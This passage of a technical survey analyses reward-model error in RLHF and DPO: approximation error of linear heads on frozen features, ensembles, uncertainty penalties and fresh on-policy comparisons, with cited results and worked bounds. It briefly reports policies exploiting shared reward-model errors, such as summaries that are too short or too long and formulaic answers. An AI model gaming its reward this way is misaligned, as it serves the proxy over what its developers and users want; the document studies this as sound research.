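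Low accuracy on frozen features can have causes other than approximation error. *OR Else* (2026) trains a head with about a million parameters on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, using 8,000 pairs, and reports 60–61% accuracy on those same pairs. Yet a least-squares linear head on 2,048 independent features would typically fit about 72% of 8,000 random labels. Training must have stopped far from the best fit to the pairs, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about the features. The paper nevertheless used this reward model for all its policy training.

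According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, the signals a linear head picks up depend on the depth of the layer it reads from and which comparisons it is trained on, and heads with similar benchmark scores can have different specialisations.

### Evidence from a 27-billion-parameter model

Larger models may represent preferences in a form that is easier to read out. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) test a model their company built on Qwen3.8-27B. A trained head maps the last hidden state to probabilities for named options, such as whether a response is correct or incorrect. The training data covered general decisions and included no reward-model data.

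They compare it with two alternatives. The first uses the same backbone's next-word probabilities for the option letters, which amounts to using the word vectors as the head. The second is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Each method had 100 labels for calibration. The table shows Brier scores, which measure the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

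| Method | PPE | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head, 27B | 0.184 | 0.297 | 0.160 | 0.214 |
| Next-word probabilities, 27B | 0.222 | 0.373 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 0.217 | 0.352 | 0.079 | 0.153 |

The trained head beat the next-word probabilities on three of the four benchmarks and tied on RewardBench 2. The hidden state evidently contains more information about correctness than the next-word probabilities capture, so v_yes − v_no is not the best available head.

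The Skywork model has less than a third as many parameters but did much better on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which consist of preference comparisons like those in its training data. The two models also differ in backbone and training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of frozen features. A head fitted to millions of preference pairs might close part of the gap in scores.

The 27B readout worked well as a reward for reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. These are single runs with fairly light optimisation, and the correctness of a final answer is a simpler target than human preferences.

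The fit was worse on problems that the policy mostly failed, where the reward model gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy trained on these problems reached 74.1% with the reward model and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that is not statistically significant. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the reward model on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

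Recalibration does not help when the hidden state lacks the information. On programming problems, answers that the readout scored above 0.9 were correct only 74% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the model reading code without running it, which means it may miss an edge case that makes the program fail a hidden test. Two programs that differ only in how they handle such a case may have almost the same features, like the two proofs in the earlier example.

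## Ways to reduce or avoid the error

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not change the approximation error, so developers have to change the features, the penalty, the pairs that annotators compare, or the training method. Each change lowers one kind of error but usually raises another or weakens a guarantee.

### Training the features

The usual remedy is to train the backbone together with the head. The frozen features are among those that training could produce, so the best features it could produce have an approximation error no larger than that of the frozen ones. Training the backbone clearly improved accuracy in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

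Training the features along with the head makes the loss non-convex. Suppose the model has one feature with a trainable weight b and a head with weight v, so scores depend on the product vb. The parameters (v, b) and (−v, −b) give the same scores and loss. Halfway between them is (0, 0), where the model predicts 50% for every pair and the loss is higher. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both endpoints. Without convexity, gradient descent may stop at a poor solution.

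The number of trainable parameters also takes the place of d. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) counts 8.4 million of them for a modest LoRA adapter on Llama-2 7B. With 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is 9.2, compared with 0.20 for a linear head on 4,096 features. Guo proves a different bound for such adapters, which can be smaller because it also depends on how far training moves the weights. For Llama-2 models trained on the Alpaca instruction dataset, this bound on the loss per token is 82% to 92% of the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. It covers only average loss on data like the training data, so it does not limit reward errors on the unusual responses an optimiser might find.

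Training can also damage features that were already right. Suppose being correct and being clear each add 2 to a response's true reward, and the pretrained model has one feature, which counts how many of these two properties a response has. Annotators only compare correct responses with incorrect ones that are equally clear. If the feature is frozen, the head learns a weight of 2, which is also right for clarity, even though no comparison tested clarity.

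If training also changes the feature, and the head starts at zero, gradient descent increases both the head's weight v and the weight b of correctness in the feature until vb = 2. With small steps, b² − v² stays at its initial value of 1, so training ends at v = 1.25 and b = 1.60. The weight of clarity in the feature is still 1, because clarity never varied within a pair. Clarity therefore adds 1.25 to the score instead of 2. No head on the new feature can fit the true reward exactly, and ε∞ has risen from 0 to 0.38.

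Kumar and colleagues described this distortion in 2022 and found that fine-tuned image classifiers could do worse than linear heads on frozen features when the test data differed from the training data. Their remedy was to fit the head first and then train the whole network. In the example, v would then start at 2, where the loss is already minimal, so the feature would not change.

Newer results on reward models from Yang and colleagues suggest the opposite, since their frozen model also did worse on benchmarks unlike its training data. Both findings can be true, because distorting the features does harm only where they already fit well, and the frozen features in that experiment fitted poorly everywhere. But the benchmarks contain ordinary responses, and fine-tuning could affect accuracy differently on responses from a strongly optimised policy.

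### Using more features

Adding features to an existing feature map can't increase ε∞, because the head can give the new features zero weight. Switching to a larger language model might increase it, because the larger model's hidden state may not contain everything in the smaller model's.

The cost is a larger estimation error. Suppose that moving from 4,096 features to 8,192, the dimensions that Liu and colleagues list for LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 70B, lowers ε∞ from 0.10 to 0.07. If all reward gaps are close to zero and the unspecified constant is 1, the corrected bound on policy loss is roughly

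2ε∞ + K(2ε∞ + 4√(d/n)),

where K is the coverage factor of the learned policy. For K = 1, this gives:

| Comparisons | Bound with 4,096 features | Bound with 8,192 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.21 | 1.42 |
| 1 million | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 10 million | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The larger feature map has the better bound only with more than about 780,000 comparisons. Even with unlimited data, its advantage nearly disappears if K grows like √d, as it can in the worst case. The two bounds are then 13.0 and 12.8, both too large to be useful. When K grows this way, doubling the number of features improves the bound only if it reduces ε∞ by at least 29%.

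With little data, fewer features can be better, as Kirin found when principal components replaced the full hidden state.

Developers could also add products of existing features, which would remove the error in the exclusive-or example. But 4,096 features have 8.4 million pairwise products, including squares, and adding them all is practical only if the reward depends on few of them. For a constructed task in which the reward depends on k of d features, Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model with an ℓ₁ penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, has an estimation error of order √(k log d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. With k = 10, d = 8.4 million and n = 100,000, that is about 0.04. DPO's estimation error in the same task is at least of order d/n, which is 84 for these values. The result assumes that the reward is exactly linear in the features, and it is unclear whether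 human preferences depend on so few products of hidden-state coordinates.

Another way to enlarge the class of rewards is to allow a longer weight vector. In the example of the two nearly identical proofs, the approximation error was at least 0.85 when θ had length at most 3. Allowing a length of 20 removes this lower limit, but for features of length 1 it also raises 1/γ, which multiplies the estimation error, from 405 to about 2 × 10¹⁷.

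### Penalising uncertain scores

Developers can keep the same features and lower the score of any response whose reward is uncertain. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues does this, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a version that needs little enough computation to use with language models. This version calculates uncertainty only from the reward model's last-layer embeddings, which it treats as the feature map of a similarity measure. A response whose embedding is unlike those in the preference data gets a higher uncertainty and a larger penalty during policy optimisation.

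A penalty computed from the features addresses estimation error but not approximation error. If two responses have identical features, they get the same score and the same penalty, even if their true rewards are very different. A harmful response can therefore go unpenalized if its features match those of a common, harmless one.

A penalty based on sampling error can also stop working as the dataset grows. In the A–B–C example, the trained head scores C, the worst response, 0.9 above B. After n comparisons of A with B, the standard error of C's estimated lead is about 18/√n. A penalty of two standard errors cancels the lead when n is below about 1,600. With more data, the penalty is too small and the policy picks C. The wider confidence set described earlier would prevent this, but only if developers knew ε∞.

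Even when the penalty works, it makes the policy avoid the best response along with the bad ones if that response is unlike anything in the data.

### Ensembles

Disagreement among several reward models, another way to estimate uncertainty, doesn't detect approximation error when the models are linear heads on one frozen backbone. The loss is convex, so if the comparisons cover every feature direction, all the heads converge to the same limit θ₀, whatever their random seeds. Heads fitted to different samples of comparisons differ only through estimation error, which vanishes as the samples grow.

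Fully trained reward models also inherit errors from their backbone. To measure this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, in *Helping or Herding?*. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task on three tasks, with a different seed each time.

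The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the reward models diverged under optimisation. When one model picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run rated its choice higher than models from other runs did. Larger models still showed this difference. On two of the tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

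An ensemble should combine reward models with different backbones, and experiments support this. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five models, combining the scores by taking their mean, their median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining seed generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and both did better than single models.

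But some errors were common to all the models, and the policy exploited them. Its summaries were too short when it was trained for factual consistency and too long when it was trained for quality. As an assistant, it overused formulaic answers. These reward models shared an architecture, a pretraining corpus and their preference labels. Using backbones from different developers might add variety, though all of them could still learn the same mistake from the preference labels. The models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to larger models.

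Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces error less when the models' errors are correlated. If the errors of k models have equal variance and each pair has correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. With five models, the root-mean-square error falls by 40% if ρ = 0.2, but by only 8% if ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.8, even an unlimited number of models would reduce it by no more than 11%.

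Averaging the outputs of five linear heads, each on a different backbone with 4,096 features, gives a linear head on all 20,480 features. Its worst-case error is at most the average of the five heads' worst-case errors. Developers fit the heads separately, so each fit estimates only 4,096 weights. This requires running five backbones on every response, and pretraining them if suitable ones don't exist.

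Each model can add a constant to all its scores for a prompt, which can also distort the median or minimum across models. Suppose one model scores two responses 0 and 1, while another scores them 6 and 5. The models disagree about the ranking, but both minimum scores come from the first model because its scores are lower. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small term to the training loss that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

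### Comparing responses from the current policy

A linear head that cannot fit the true reward everywhere may still fit it well on the outputs the policy produces. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy moves θ₀ towards the best head for those outputs.

The earlier Gaussian example shows what this can achieve. The true reward is r* = z − 0.1(z² − 1), where the feature z has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. If a policy shifts the mean to m, the best linear fit to its responses has slope 1 − 0.2m. Optimising a linear reward with that slope under a KL penalty of strength β moves the mean to (1 − 0.2m)/β. The policy and the head are therefore consistent with each other when

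m = 1/(β + 0.2).

The table compares this policy with one trained only on comparisons from the reference policy. It treats preference training as least squares, which is a good approximation when reward gaps are small.

| β | True reward, comparisons from the reference policy | True reward, comparisons from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.88 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.22 |
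| 0.05 | −20 | 2.40 |

Fresh comparisons prevent the collapse at small β. At larger β they lower the true reward, because the learned reward has a smaller slope and the policy moves less. The remaining approximation error is small here. At β = 0.1, the best possible KL-regularised policy has a true reward of 2.29. Its mean is the same as that of the policy in the table, but its variance is smaller, and no linear reward can narrow the distribution.

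The consistent policy is harder to reach than it looks from the formula. If developers fully optimise the policy after every round at β = 0.1, its mean goes from 0 to 10, then to −10, then to 30. If the policy moves only a quarter of the way each time, its mean goes from 0 to 2.5, 3.1 and 3.3, and settles at 3.33. In the summarization experiments on off-policy correction, most of the gain also came from letting the policy move in stages.

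The error also depends on which responses annotators compare. In the A–B–C example with β = 0.1, the first policy produces C 99.98% of the time. If annotators compare two responses from this policy, only about one pair in 3,000 contains two different responses. Comparing a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy works better. If developers add as many of these pairs as the original data contained, the slope changes from +1 to about −0.95 and C ranks last. But A ranks above B, and no amount of new data can correct this because no linear head can put B first.

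Fresh comparisons also weaken the guarantee, because the pairs in later rounds depend on the labels from earlier ones and the bounds for a fixed dataset no longer apply directly. The head also becomes less accurate in regions the policy has left, so using it to score responses from another policy could be a mistake. In the Gaussian example, the head's slope at the consistent policy is 0.33, while the true slope at the old mean is 1.

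### Direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy has an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). If the policy is log-linear in the frozen features, this reward is linear in them, and DPO converges to the same head as reward modelling, with the same approximation error.

Nika and colleagues nevertheless derive a bound for DPO whose error term can shrink. Their Theorem 6.2 states that, with high probability,

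policy loss ≤ D + Θ(Λ_P d_P/(βn)) + min{2ε_app, O(β KL(π_θ* ‖ π*))}.

D is the loss due to regularisation, as in the paper's bound for RLHF. The policy has d_P features with coverage number Λ_P. π* is the optimal KL-regularised policy, and π_θ* is its best log-linear approximation. According to the paper, with β of order 1/√n, DPO's bound keeps improving as n grows, provided the KL divergence stays bounded.

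The O in this bound omits a very large constant. In the proof, the last term is βY exp(2B) KL(π_θ* ‖ π*), where Y is the number of possible responses and B limits the length of θ. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 50 tokens, Y is 10²⁵⁰.

The condition on the KL divergence is also a problem. For any policy π, β KL(π ‖ π*) equals the gap between π's value of E[r*] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) and the maximum. As β goes to zero, this gap becomes the ordinary policy loss. In the A–B–C example, every log-linear policy on the single feature has a loss of at least 0.066, so β KL(π ‖ π*) cannot fall to zero, and the divergence grows without limit as β shrinks.

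The same happens in general under the theorem's assumptions. Features have length at most 1 and θ has length at most B, so a log-linear policy gives every response a probability of at least exp(−2B)/Y. For a single prompt, the policy's loss is therefore at least exp(−2B)/Y times the range of the true reward. Multiplying this loss by the proof's constant, Y exp(2B), gives at least the whole range. So in the limit of small β, the term is no smaller than the largest loss any policy could have.

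The rest of the proof has the same gap as the RLHF proof, because its estimation term comes from a theorem that assumes a linear reward. Without that assumption, DPO need not converge to π_θ*, as the three-response example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows.

Whether DPO or RLHF does better depends on which of them can represent its target. Shi and colleagues work this out for unlimited data and exact optimisation:

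| Reward model can represent r* | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the optimal policy, RLHF may not |
| No | No | Either can be better; they are equal if the two classes match |

The third row applies to a linear head on frozen features combined with a policy class that can represent the optimal policy. Such a class can also express r* as an implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO's advantage here comes from its richer class of rewards, so a larger or fully trained reward model could have the same advantage. Shi and colleagues note that InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its policy had 175 billion.

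When neither the reward class nor the policy class is rich enough but the two match, online DPO can do better than both RLHF and standard DPO. It collects new comparisons during training, which gives it the benefit of fresh data described above. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampling scheme called PILAF, which mixes ordinary pairs from the current policy with pairs in which one response comes from a policy further from the reference than the current one and the other from a policy closer to the reference. Under this scheme, the gradient of the DPO loss approximates that of the true regularised objective, but less accurately when the implicit reward fits r* poorly. If the reward model is exact and only the policy class is too small, online DPO with PILAF can still do worse than RLHF.

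*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proposes another correction, AuxDPO, which adds a free number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty keeps these numbers close to changes in reward that would not affect the best policy in the class.

In the three-response example, the true rewards are (1, 2, 0) and the implicit reward is (θ, −θ, 0). AuxDPO can add any δ of the form (a, a, b) to the implicit reward. With θ = −0.5 and δ = (1.5, 1.5, 0), the total equals the true rewards. This solution doesn't depend on how often annotators compare each pair, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses. With β = 1, the expected true reward rises from 1 to 1.20, whereas DPO can lower it.

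The paper proves that, with unlimited data and large β, AuxDPO approaches the RLHF solution for the true reward. In the practical version, n pairs provide 2n free numbers, the entries of δ, and the penalty imposes one condition for each of the policy's d parameters. According to the paper, n will likely be much smaller than d, so there are more conditions than free numbers. Unless the policy's gradients are linearly dependent, only δ = 0 satisfies all the conditions, so a very strong penalty would turn AuxDPO back into DPO.

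It worked well in the paper's experiments. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on either general preference data or part of the test's own questions. IPO and DPOP are other variants of DPO.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
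| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

These comparisons do not include RLHF. The theoretical case for moving towards RLHF also assumes an accurate reward model, and a linear head with approximation error doesn't meet that condition.

Guo makes a stronger claim for RLHF. Let m be the largest difference between the true preference probabilities and those of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. Guo's Theorem 3.7 states that the policy loss of DPO is at least of order m, while that of RLHF is at most of order m². But the theorem assumes that the reward class contains a reward within a constant times m² of r*, so it does not cover larger approximation errors.

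Training may not find an accurate reward even when the model class contains one. Suppose a fraction m = 0.1 of the labels are coin flips and the true reward gap is 2. The better response then wins 84.3% of the time instead of 88.1%, and a reward model of unlimited capacity, trained by maximum likelihood, learns a gap of 1.68. The error of 0.32 is first order in m, so halving m roughly halves it.

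In Guo's simulations, RLHF lost less reward than DPO, but its loss did not grow at the predicted second-order rate. With the largest reward model, raising m from 0 to 0.1 lowered RLHF's expected reward by 0.056, and raising m from 0 to 0.2 lowered it by 0.101. DPO's expected reward fell about twice as much, by 0.120 and 0.210. Doubling m from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore slightly less than doubled both losses, whereas a second-order loss would have quadrupled.
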